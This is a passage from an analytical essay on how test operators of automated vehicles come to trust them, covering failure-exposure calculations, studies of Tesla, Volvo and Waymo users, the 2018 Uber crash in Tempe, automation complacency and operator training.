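Suppose that serious failures happen at a constant average rate, and that they are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more or less likely. If the vehicle fails once every m hours on average, the chance of seeing no failures in t hours is

P(none) = e^(−t/m),

where e is about 2.718. With one serious failure per 100 hours, an eight-hour day has about a 92% chance of showing none. If 12 new operators each spend a day in such a vehicle, about 11 of them will go home having seen nothing seriously wrong.

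To find how long an operator needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, set P(none) to 5% and solve for t:

t = m × ln 20, or about 3m.

That comes to about 300 hours, or seven and a half 40-hour weeks. If the vehicle fails once every five hours, it takes only about 15 hours.

| Average time between serious failures | Chance that an eight-hour day shows none | Time for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | In 40-hour weeks |
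|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 20% | 15 hours | 0.4 |
| 20 hours | 67% | 60 hours | 1.5 |
| 100 hours | 92% | 300 hours | 7.5 |
| 500 hours | 98% | 1,500 hours | 37 |

A better vehicle therefore takes longer to get to know through experience. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, the operator needs ten times as many hours to see one. Someone supervising an early prototype will probably see a serious failure by the end of the second day, but with a nearly finished vehicle it may take most of a year. So no single familiarisation period suits every vehicle, and a company that relies on experience alone should lengthen the period as its vehicle improves.

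The 300 hours include only time spent watching the automation drive, which is less than the time spent at work. An operator who supervises for four hours a day, five days a week, needs 15 weeks to reach 300 hours. Early takeovers add to this because they prevent failures the operator would otherwise have seen. An operator who prevents half of the failures this way needs 600 hours instead of 300.

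### What a failure-free day can show

Operators can rule out a terrible vehicle within days. A vehicle that fails every five hours on average has a 20% chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a failure, compared with 92% for one that fails every 100 hours. An operator who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after one day without a failure, think the better vehicle about 4.6 times as likely as the worse one. After a 40-hour week without a failure, it is about 2,000 times as likely.

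It takes much longer to tell a fairly good vehicle from a very good one. If a vehicle is at first equally likely to average one failure every 100 hours or one every 1,000, a day without a failure makes the better rate only 1.07 times as likely as the worse one. A week without a failure makes it 1.4 times as likely, and even 300 hours make it only about 15 times as likely.

A takeover decision can require even more precise knowledge. In the earlier example with the cyclist and the van, the operator should take over if the chance of failure is above 0.5%. A vehicle that fails in 0.5% of such encounters has about a 5% chance of getting through 600 of them without a failure, so the operator would need to see about 600 clean encounters to be reasonably sure that the failure rate is lower. At ten a day, that takes 12 working weeks. The operator would also have to let the vehicle proceed every time,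 though they shouldn't do that until they are sure.

Seeing one kind of failure doesn't reveal the others. Suppose the vehicle has five different faults, each of which causes a serious failure every 500 hours on average. Together they cause one failure per 100 hours. After 300 hours, the operator has a 95% chance of having seen at least one of the five, but only about a 2% chance of having seen them all. The operator would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time supervision, to have a 95% chance of seeing all five.

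The failure rate is often not constant, because vehicles tend to fail in particular places and conditions. If all the failures happen in the rain, and it rains for a tenth of the time, an average of one failure per 100 hours means one per ten hours of rain. An operator who works only in the rain has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 30 hours, while one who works through a dry month will see none. A company can therefore speed up learning by sending operators where it knows the vehicle tends to fail, or by staging failures in a simulator, but it can't do this for faults it doesn't know about.

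### Tesla customers after months or years of use

The best evidence on long experience comes from customers rather than test drivers. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for at least six months, 15 of whom were heavy users. The interviews took place between March and July 2024.

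Many of them said familiarity came gradually, as they used the system in different settings. They learned its usual patterns and got better at spotting early signs of difficulty, such as certain lane markings or intersection layouts. One said taking over stopped being scary after the first few times, because "you kind of know what to expect".

Another customer still didn't fully trust the system after using it for two and a half years. At intersections they had driven through "a hundred times", the car would do the same thing 98 times and then suddenly do something else. These numbers are surely a figure of speech, but they help show how little a first day can reveal. If the car behaves oddly on 2% of passes through an intersection, an operator who drives a short loop and passes it 32 times in a day has a 52% chance of seeing nothing odd.

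However, long use doesn't guarantee good evidence. One customer gained confidence during a severe storm when "you could barely see out the front windshield", because they thought the car saw everything and drove perfectly. With so little visibility, they were in a poor position to judge how well the car could see the road.

The interviews can't show that learning these things took months. Mukherjee and colleagues never measured what the customers could predict, and some may have learned most of it in the first two weeks. Requiring six months of active use also left out people who had tried the system and soon given up on it.

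In Dikmen (2017), *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, 109 Tesla owners who had used Autopilot reported trusting it more than they had at first. On a five-point scale, they rated their current trust at 4.02 on average and recalled an initial level of 2.83. They completed the survey in April and May 2016, and Tesla had released Autopilot the previous October, so they had used it for about seven months at most.

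About 62% of the owners had experienced at least one unexpected event with Autopilot, and trust had risen both among them and among those who hadn't. Most of the events involved trouble detecting lanes, and in some the car tried to take an exit ramp or veered towards oncoming traffic. Almost all of these owners took over, and most switched the automation back on once they were past the problem.

This supports the idea that trust can keep growing despite failures, but it doesn't show that the growth takes months. The owners gave both ratings in the same survey, so most of the rise could have happened on their first afternoon. People who have become comfortable with a system may also exaggerate how nervous they were at the start. Almost all the owners still used Autopilot, so the survey would have missed people who stopped because of a bad experience.

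The survey also doesn't show that the owners' trust was well founded. Among those who had experienced an unexpected event, trust was almost unrelated to how risky they thought the event was. These owners also recalled less initial trust than the other owners. Dikmen suggests that warier owners may have explored the system's limits more, or been quicker to count odd behaviour as a failure. If so, operators who start with the least trust may learn the most about what can go wrong, unless they take over too early to see it.

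There is better evidence that behaviour keeps changing after the first days. In *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 Boston-area drivers each borrowed a Volvo for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist feature could steer and control speed, but the driver had to supervise it. Cameras recorded how often the drivers did distracting tasks by hand or took both hands off the wheel.

In two of the three groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to do these things in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did them often throughout. So drivers in two groups were still changing how they supervised the car after two weeks of regular driving, long after trust ratings had levelled off in other studies. But the cameras measured attention, not trust, and the drivers may have been getting careless rather than learning more about the car.

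### What happens to trust between drives

Operators take weekends and holidays off, so their trust also needs to last between shifts. Hunter and colleagues' volunteers tended to drift back towards their starting level of trust during their week away from the simulator, although some of this could be noise in the ratings.

Hunter and colleagues also looked at each question separately. Suspicion reversed most strongly, with a correlation of about −0.8 between the change in the first session and the change during the week. After the gap, 84% of the volunteers were at least as suspicious of the car as before, and 80% were at least as confident in it. Both figures include anyone who gave the same answers both times.

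If the drift is real, an operator who trains for one day and starts work a week later may have lost some of the trust they gained. They could need several sessions over several weeks before that trust lasts. The experiment can't confirm this because it included only one gap, and later gaps might matter much less than the first. The car's failures were also fairly mild, since it braked abruptly at intersections in a simulator where nobody could get hurt. A test driver will probably remember a near miss with a cyclist for longer than a week.

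### Starting again after an update

Months of experience are most useful if the vehicle stays the same. Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog argue that Autopilot can't be considered a complete product because Tesla keeps changing it. A vehicle under development may change even more often.

Suppose a test vehicle has one serious failure per 100 hours and gets new software every two weeks, after the operator has supervised it for 80 hours. The operator has only a 55% chance of seeing a failure before the next version arrives, and will never spend 300 hours with any version. If each update made all earlier experience useless, the operator could never develop well-founded trust from experience alone. The view that trust takes months therefore makes sense only if much of what operators learn about one version still applies to the next.

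Customers' accounts suggest that some trust carries over after an update, but that they have to check whether it still holds. One person interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again" and relearn what the car could do. Others also needed time to adjust. Still, one had noticed that "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for no apparent reason, became less frequent in newer versions, a comparison that requires remembering the older ones.

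*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) gives two more examples from interviews with Tesla users. One driver distrusted the car's lane changes because it often ended up in the wrong lane. Their trust began to recover after an update made the car ask for confirmation before changing lanes and they then had a very smooth trip. Another driver described getting used to each new stage of the software in turn, from lane changes and motorway ramps to city traffic.

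Some of the customers in Nordhoff and De Winter's study retested each version on familiar roads. This is a sensible way to find out what has changed, because the road stays the same, but it can miss a new fault that appears only somewhere else.

Experience with the old version can also make the new one harder to understand. In *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied how well drivers understand driver-assistance systems after updates that arrive over the internet. Features that stayed the same helped drivers understand the new system, while inconsistencies between the two systems hindered them. An operator who has spent months learning when the car moves over for a van might therefore be worse prepared than a newcomer if an update changes the timing.

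Kim also found that trying a new system can affect confidence and understanding differently. People who had tried a collision warning and intervention system were more confident that they understood it, but they didn't understand it any better. People who had tried a driving assistance system understood it better but weren't necessarily more confident. In both cases, a company that asks operators whether they feel ready after an update could easily get the wrong answer.

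Written notes help only if they describe changes in enough detail. In Dikmen's survey, 79% of Autopilot users had read the release notes to learn about its features, and 74% had used online forums. About 70% had used at least two sources, and Dikmen suggests the notes may have given them an incomplete picture.

Even researchers can struggle to find out what an update does. The Volvos used by Reagan and colleagues received two updates that the researchers hadn't requested. The dealer's documents confirmed the first update but gave little detail, so a researcher who knew the cars took a test drive. The automated steering now stayed on more consistently through curves and past exits, where it had tended to drop out. A driver who expected it to drop out there would have had to learn a new pattern.

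The first group of drivers in this study took part before both updates, the second between them and the third afterwards. The third group spent 9.0% of the recorded time holding a phone, compared with 1.9% and 0.8% for the other two. This difference can't be attributed to the updates, because the third group's training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits. With only nine or ten drivers in each group, one or two habitual phone users could also have made a large difference.

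Updates can change how the car monitors its driver as well as how it drives. In 2026, the Miami Herald reported that version 14.3.3 of Full Self-Driving gave drivers fewer alerts when they looked away from the road. A driver who relied on these alerts would have to monitor their own attention more closely, even if the car drove better.

### New places and new weather

An operator's experience in one city may not apply in the next. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has more practice entering new cities than most developers. Panigrahi, a Waymo executive, told Fast Company (2025) that highways look much more alike across states, while surface streets have "more nuances". Months of highway experience should therefore transfer better to a new city than the same time on city streets.

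Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company deals with these differences. It compares the vehicles' performance in each new city with an established baseline, looks for unusual local features, and adjusts the software where necessary. The company claims to find fewer local differences with each city. That is encouraging for the software, but an operator who has worked in only one city lacks that range of experience.

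Longer shifts can't make certain weather or public events happen sooner. An operator who starts in Detroit in May could complete 300 hours by July without seeing any snow. Before its current expansion, Waymo regularly tested there in winter to prepare its vehicles for snow and ice (Waymo, 2025).

Even vehicles with a very long record can fail in unusual conditions. Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* reports that Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 220 million miles (about 350 million km) without a human driver, yet some had driven onto flooded roads in extreme weather. During Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco, several got stuck in traffic until their batteries ran out, and another drove towards fireworks. An operator who started the previous August could have supervised there for ten months without seeing a night like that.

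### How long Waymo keeps operators on board

Waymo's public announcements give a rough idea of how long a developer supervises its vehicles in a new city before removing the operator, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist. According to *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit* (Wessling, 2025), the company started driving in all three cities on 3 November 2025.

Driverless operation began in Las Vegas in July 2026, according to the news site Electrek, about eight months after the November start. Waymo (2026) announced on 8 July that San Diego, Denver and Tampa would soon follow, with rides at first only for employees. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) records that the first members of the public could ride in those three cities from September, about ten months after the November start in San Diego.

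Driverless testing took longer to begin in Detroit. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026), an article from early autumn, reports that the cars had been in the area for ten or eleven months and were just starting to drive without anyone at the wheel. Snow could be one reason for the difference, but an analyst quoted in the article said that progress also depends on each state's permit rules.

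These periods are approximate. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) dates testing with a safety driver there to "earlier this year", which would make the supervised period shorter than eight months. But Waymo (2025) had visited San Diego before the November launch and found that its software was adapting easily.

The process used to take years. Waymo began its early-rider programme in the Phoenix area in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 (Waymo, 2022). Supervision also starts again when the vehicle changes. In July 2026, Waymo was beginning to test its sixth-generation system in a new Hyundai model with a specialist on board, although it was already using the system in other vehicles.

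Over those eight months, Waymo was deciding whether the vehicle could safely drive with nobody at the wheel, which is a more demanding question than whether an attentive operator should step in at a particular moment. The eight months therefore don't measure how long an operator needs to trust the vehicle. Waymo's announcements also don't include the specialists' opinions. A specialist might have trusted the car to drive alone by Christmas, or might still have had doubts in July, and the launch date could have been the same.

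Much of the time also goes on other work. In Detroit, Waymo first mapped the streets and adapted its software to local traffic arrangements, then spent months driving with monitors on board while it dealt with local officials. A spokesman said the company would serve riders once it had validated the technology in the city and its local operations were ready. Eight months of testing in a city also doesn't mean any one specialist spent eight months there.

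The timelines still somewhat support the view that good evidence takes months to collect. Waymo has competitors and other reasons to hurry, yet it supervised its vehicles for months in cities where it was using a system it already knew well. But it collected this evidence from many vehicles at once, which a single operator can't do.

### Learning from other operators' hours

One objection to the exposure calculation is that operators don't have to see every failure themselves. If 100 vehicles run the same software, they accumulate 300 hours of driving in three hours. A single operator would need about 30,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that causes one failure per 10,000 hours. Hindustan Times puts Waymo's US fleet at around 4,000 robotaxis in May 2026. If they all ran the same software, they would drive that many hours in less than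 a day.

By October 2026, Waymo (2026) had counted 270 million autonomous miles (about 435 million km). An operator averaging 40 km/h would cover 12,000 km in 300 hours. The exposure calculation therefore applies only to what operators can learn from their own driving. A company could also tell every operator each morning about the previous day's serious failures across its fleet.

Some customers already learn about a system's weaknesses from other users before encountering them themselves. Several of the people Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed had heard about phantom braking, hesitant merging or difficult intersections this way. One said that reading posts and watching videos had helped them know what to look out for.

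Fleet totals are much less useful than such specific warnings. Waymo claims that its vehicles are involved in 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers. Even if this is right, it is an average over many trips, and an operator approaching the cyclist and the van needs to know how the vehicle behaves in that situation. The total also combines different cities and software versions, and a test driver may be supervising a version that the rest of the fleet doesn't have yet.

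Pooled evidence is most useful to an operator when the company sorts it by manoeuvre, location, weather and software version. Someone also has to work out what the vehicle would have done if the operator had not taken over, or the fleet's records will have the same gaps as an individual operator's memory. A new operator could then learn within a day about faults that would take years to encounter in person.

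Operators who learn about a fault on the first day may no longer expect it three months later. In the cruise-control study, drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. Operators are unlikely to encounter rare faults, so a company that relies on briefings would have to repeat them and regularly check that its operators still know where the vehicle is likely to fail.

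## The case that trust built quickly weakens supervision

The main worry about building trust quickly is that operators will pay less attention. Their job is to catch the vehicle's mistakes, and someone who comes to trust the vehicle after a few uneventful hours may stop watching for them. Even an operator who knows exactly where the vehicle tends to fail can miss a failure while looking at something else. If quickly built trust does reduce attention, a company that finds a way to build it in a day will make its tests more dangerous, even though its operators feel more comfortable.

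Psychologists call inadequate monitoring of an automated system "automation complacency". According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring. People are worse at detecting failures when the automation rarely fails, so supervision tends to weaken as a system becomes more reliable.

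### How a better vehicle can lead to more missed failures

Let m again be the average number of hours between serious failures, and s the share of those failures that the operator misses. In 1,000 hours of driving, the number of missed failures is

1,000 × s/m.

Suppose an early prototype fails every ten hours and its wary operator misses 1% of the failures, so one gets through in 1,000 hours. Engineers then make failures ten times rarer, but the operator relaxes and starts missing 20% of them. Two failures now get through in the same time, which makes the test twice as dangerous even though the vehicle has improved.

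These numbers are invented, and the improvement would still help if the share that operators miss rose less than tenfold. Whether real operators relax that much has to be measured, and most of the relevant experiments used ordinary drivers.

### Raising and lowering trust with an introduction

In the most direct test, researchers gave 40 people an introduction to a Level 3 vehicle before they had any experience of it. The introduction was meant to raise trust in one group and lower it in the other. Everyone then took a 17-minute simulated motorway drive. The difference in reported trust between the groups was medium-sized.

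Participants also had a task unrelated to driving, and the researchers tracked where they looked. The group with the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the task. Partway through the drive, everyone had to take over to avoid a collision. The first group took 1.15 seconds longer on average to do so, and six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

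At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels about 13 metres in 1.15 seconds. The difference in collisions between the groups is also unlikely to be due to chance. If each group had 20 people and the introductions made no difference, all six collisions would fall in the same group only about 2% of the time.

The drive included two situations in which taking over was optional, and the researchers report that the trust-raised group had between 3.65 and 5 times higher odds of overruling the automation in them. This is puzzling, because people who trust a vehicle more should overrule it less. The wording may be a mistake, or these drivers may have been quicker to interfere when nothing was wrong and slower when something was. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on that part of the experiment.

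The experiment is still good evidence that a few minutes of reassurance can make a driver less safe, but it is weaker evidence that trust itself was the cause. An introduction that lowers trust presumably mentions things that can go wrong, so the drivers who received it may have avoided the obstacle because they knew what to look out for. A company could give its operators the same knowledge without making them distrust the vehicle in general. The participants were also allowed to look away from the road, unlike test drivers.

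### Trustful and distrustful drivers over half an hour

People also differ in how much they trust automation before they try it. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, measured the trust of 90 people by email, then invited the 20 most trusting and 20 most distrustful to drive a simulator. The vehicle drove itself along a motorway at 130 km/h for about 30 minutes. Participants could read, use their phones or play games on a tablet, but they couldn't take over the driving.

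The trustful drivers spent 28.3% of their time watching the road, compared with 43.4% for the distrustful drivers. Both groups looked at the road and instruments less often after the first ten minutes, and the number of these glances then levelled off. The vehicle braked hard twice, once for roadworks and once behind a slow lorry. Both groups then looked at the road more, but the effect wore off.

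Rising trust doesn't easily explain this fall in attention. On a six-point scale, trust rose by 0.77 in the distrustful group and by only 0.08 in the trustful group, yet the number of glances fell in much the same way in both. The cause was probably something else, such as boredom or, as Manchon and colleagues suggest, getting used to the simulator. The difference in how much trust rose is also uncertain, because some people selected for extreme scores will have scored that way by chance, and their next scores will tend to move back towards the average.

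Gender may also explain the difference in road-watching between the groups. Fourteen of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, compared with six of the 20 trustful drivers, and one of the analyses found that gender affected where people looked. More importantly, watching the road served no purpose in this vehicle because nobody could take over. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they have no duty to supervise, and in that situation even the distrustful drivers looked away more than half the time.

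### Why the length of a glance matters

The share of time spent watching the road is only a rough guide to safety. Suppose an operator looks away for a third of the time, and must look up within two seconds of a hazard appearing to have time to respond. If every glance away lasts one second, the operator always looks up in time. If every glance lasts six seconds, the operator will miss any hazard that appears in the first four, which comes to

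1/3 × 4/6, or about 22% of hazards.

After about 20 minutes, the drivers in Manchon and colleagues' study glanced at their phones and other activities less often but for longer each time, which seems more dangerous.

An operator with this habit may take a long time to learn that it is dangerous. If the vehicle has one serious failure per 100 hours, an operator who misses 22% of them will miss one every 450 hours on average, or about every 11 working weeks. Most long glances at a phone end safely, so, like needless takeovers, they give the operator no sign that they were mistakes.

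### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure of supervision by a trained test driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's operator was alone in the vehicle, which was travelling at about 72 km/h.

The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the vehicle's data and a camera facing the operator:

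| Seconds before impact | Vehicle | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 70 km/h | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve and enters the straight section | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
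| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation switches off as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

The software repeatedly switched its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

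The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the vehicle was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at 72 km/h to travel more than half a kilometre. It happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, about 23 minutes earlier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

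### What Uber's procedures lacked

Uber prohibited operators from using phones, and a camera could have shown whether they complied, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. It had no evidence that it had reviewed any recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash.

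Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test vehicles carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. To run more vehicles, Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per vehicle.

Removing the second person probably also weakened the phone rule. Uber encouraged operators to report each other's violations, but an operator working alone has no colleague in the vehicle to report them.

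Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations did that job as well as his own.

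### Whether overtrust caused it

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This description is reasonable, but the term can mean two things. One definition quoted in the report is an unjustified assumption that the system is working properly, which is close to overtrust. Another is simply paying too little attention to the automation. An operator who watches television for half an hour is complacent in the second sense, whatever she believes about the vehicle.

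Nobody measured how much the operator trusted the vehicle, and her behaviour fits several explanations. She may have thought it would stop for anyone in the road, or that it might not but nothing was likely to happen that evening. She may also have found the work dull and expected nobody to check the recordings.

She started the show at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before she drove onto a public road, which is evidence against a gradual loss of concentration during the trip. Boredom on earlier shifts could still have led her to start the show.

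The crash is also a poor example of trust that formed too quickly, because any carelessness that came from good experience could have developed over months. The operator had held the job for about nine months and had supervised 73 laps of the 18 km route since finishing her training, or about 1,300 km. Her training lasted at least three weeks and covered jaywalking pedestrians, using motorised dummies. In late 2017 she received an award for her overall performance.

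Slow familiarisation may not cure complacency. Months in a vehicle that rarely fails give an operator more evidence about it, but also get them used to nothing going wrong. The introduction experiment suggests that unearned trust can weaken supervision within minutes, and the Tempe crash suggests that an operator with long experience can be just as inattentive.

### Noticing that a car has started to tailgate

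In Tempe, the vehicle gave the operator no useful warning. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to study a subtler failure, in which the automation begins to follow the car ahead too closely. They recruited 72 volunteers and analysed data from 50, aged 19 to 39.

Each volunteer supervised four trips of about five minutes. The car normally stayed at least seven seconds from a collision with the car ahead. Between the second and fourth minutes, the researchers cut this margin to 3.5 seconds. On two trips, drivers received a message to brake when the margin fell below five seconds. On the other two, they had to notice the drop themselves.

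After each trip, the drivers rated how well they understood the system, whether they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it seemed. With a warning, these ratings averaged 4.96 out of 7 in light traffic and 4.35 in heavy traffic. Without one, they averaged 3.89 in both. Drivers' general trust in automated vehicles fell over the session. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in one dropped from 74% to 28%.

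Correa-Jullian and colleagues report only these ratings, not how many drivers noticed the tailgating, how quickly they took over or how many crashed, so their results can't show whether trust made anyone worse at noticing it. Even with those figures, the experiment wouldn't test for complacency in operators who have seen hundreds of trips without a failure. The car failed on every trip, so drivers had good reason to look for trouble from the second trip onwards.

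It would be more useful to compare, in the same data, drivers who had warnings only on their first trips with drivers who had them only on later trips. If those who started with warnings were slower to notice the silent failures, this would suggest that they had come to rely on the warnings. A developer should want to know this before training operators on a vehicle that always warns them in time.

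### Recent crashes with safety monitors on board

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with human safety monitors on board. By mid-February 2026, it had reported 14 crashes to the federal regulator, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla at first withheld its descriptions of the crashes, but later released them for all 17 reported up to March 2026.

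Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* says the automation wasn't at fault in most of them, but describes some as concerning. The news site EVwire reports that the average speed was 5.9 mph (about 9 km/h) and that most of the vehicles had a monitor inside. In one crash, which even a vigilant monitor could not have prevented, another car drove into the back of a robotaxi waiting to turn left.

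At least two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving the car and a safety monitor sat behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitor was supervising a human driver rather than the automation. These crashes show that having a person in the seat doesn't guarantee a successful takeover, but they are weak evidence about trust in automated driving.

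A mild crash record doesn't show that operators are supervising well, because a long glance at a phone appears in the record only when something goes wrong during it. Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the year and a half before the Tempe crash. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, usually from behind. Someone reading that list in early 2018 might have concluded that other drivers were the main danger, but the list couldn't show how long operators were looking at their phones.

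Judging whether Tesla's monitors are attentive would require data on where they look and how often they prevent a crash, which the crash reports were not designed to provide.

### Trusting a vehicle and still watching it

One reply is that a good supervisor can trust a vehicle and still watch it closely. An operator may believe, correctly, that a vehicle fails only once in 100 hours, and still monitor it every minute because it could fail at any time. The Dutch driving assessors did much the same when they kept monitoring a car that allowed them to look away.

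This shows that people with the right habits can trust the vehicle and stay vigilant for an hour or so. Defenders of this view usually add that operators need proper training, enough rest, a clear task, and someone checking that they do it.

The Tempe operator met some of these conditions. She had passed her training, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was fatigued. She'd had time for about seven hours of sleep and had been on the road for less than 40 minutes. But nobody was checking on her, and her job combined watching the road with recording events on a tablet. The crash shows that training and rest aren't always enough, though a single case can't establish that the missing conditions would have saved the pedestrian.

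When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle, installed a camera that detected when the driver looked away, and gave operators more training on distraction. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Before the crash, they could drive for ten hours and go four and a half hours without a compulsory break.

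The NTSB concluded that adding a second operator and a new camera "begins to address" the weaknesses in Uber's oversight. This is an expert judgement rather than a measured result. Even a perfect record afterwards would have been hard to attribute to these two changes, because Uber also improved the software, restored the Volvo's emergency braking, and limited testing to a one-mile (1.6 km) loop at no more than 40 km/h.

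### What a second operator can add

A second operator can make a missed failure much less likely. If each person misses 10% of failures and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same failure only 1% of the time. But if the second person looks up from a laptop only when the first one reacts, the pair will miss 10%, as one person would. Real crews probably fall between these figures. Two people who chat may be distracted at the same time, and each may watch less carefully because the other is there.

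A second person in the passenger seat may also be too slow to help in an emergency that lasts three seconds. Without a brake pedal, they can only shout, and the driver then has to look up, understand and respond.

The strongest argument for a second person in Tempe is that an operator would find it much harder to watch television for half an hour with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB similarly describes the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. This benefit doesn't depend on the second person spotting hazards.

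Uber's records might have shown whether operators broke the phone rule more often when working alone than in pairs. The NTSB reports only that 18 operators broke it, and a fair comparison would also have to account for how often supervisors checked each kind of crew.

### What a camera can detect

Uber's new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat had looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. In the Tempe crash, the operator last looked down about six seconds before the impact, and on the NTSB's figures she had to start braking hard about two seconds before it to stop in time. A chime three seconds into that glance would have left her about one second to look up, recognise the pedestrian and brake, while a chime after two seconds would have left about two.

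The system would probably have helped more by acting earlier in the trip. In about the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The 26.5-second glance had come well before that. A supervisor who received reports of these glances could have called her and ended the test.

Cameras are much worse at detecting an operator who looks at the road while thinking about something else. An operator who wants to avoid the chime can also learn to keep glances just under the limit. Even this would be an improvement if, as assumed earlier, the operator must look up within two seconds, because an operator misses far fewer hazards during a three-second glance than during a six-second one. But a company can't conclude from a drop in alerts that its operators have become better at noticing hazards. It would need to test this directly, perhaps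 by staging harmless failures on a closed track and counting how many they catch.

### Telling overtrust from boredom and fatigue

The right remedy depends on why an operator stopped watching. Someone who wrongly believes that the vehicle can handle jaywalkers needs to see evidence that it can't. That evidence may do little for an operator who is bored or has slept only four hours, and who already knows the vehicle's limits. Those operators may need shorter stints or a day off, and telling them to trust the vehicle less could make them take over needlessly when they are paying attention.

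A company can start to separate overtrust from boredom, bad habits and fatigue by asking operators before each shift how many serious failures they expect in the next 100 hours of driving. It can then compare their answers with the vehicle's record and with where they look during the shift. An operator who expects no failures from a vehicle that averages one is overtrusting it. If an operator expects one but still looks away for long periods early in the shift, boredom or a bad habit is more likely. Attention that starts well and steadily worsens over several hours suggests fatigue, although boredom can also build up over a shift. Comparing rested and tired operators on the same route would help distinguish fatigue from boredom.

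The causes can also occur together. A bored operator who looks at a phone without incident may gradually conclude that the vehicle doesn't need watching. In that case the overtrust follows the inattention, so a company that measured only trust would notice the problem late.

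## Whether training, simulation and explanation can replace months of experience

People who argue that operators need months with a vehicle assume that operators have to learn its limits on the road. If a company could teach those limits beforehand, a new operator might start the first shift knowing most of what a colleague took half a year to learn. But teaching that only made operators more confident would do more harm than good, because they would trust the vehicle without knowing where it fails.

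In most of the experiments on this question, ordinary drivers received brief training and then drove a simulated car. The closest evidence from experienced supervisors comes from two people who operate search-and-rescue robots.

### An hour of training before the first drive

In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) divided 84 people with little or no knowledge of automated driving into four groups. One group had no training. The other three spent about an hour learning what the automation could do, how its sensors worked and how to take over. One of the three watched everything on a monitor, while the other two practised takeovers in virtual reality (VR), one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

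Everyone then used a driving simulator in three blocks, watching a nature documentary while the automation drove. In each block, the vehicle came to a blocked lane and issued a takeover request ten seconds in advance. Ebnali and colleagues call these events failures, although the vehicle detected the blocked lane and issued the request every time.

| Training | Score on a knowledge test | Time to take over at the first blocked lane |
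|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.6 seconds |
| Video | 46% | 3.7 seconds |
| VR with a game controller | 63% | 2.9 seconds |
| VR with a wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.8 seconds |

At the first blocked lane, the slowest group's takeover time was 1.8 seconds longer than the fastest group's, which is 20 metres of travel at 40 km/h. Takeover times didn't differ significantly between the groups at the second or third blocked lane.

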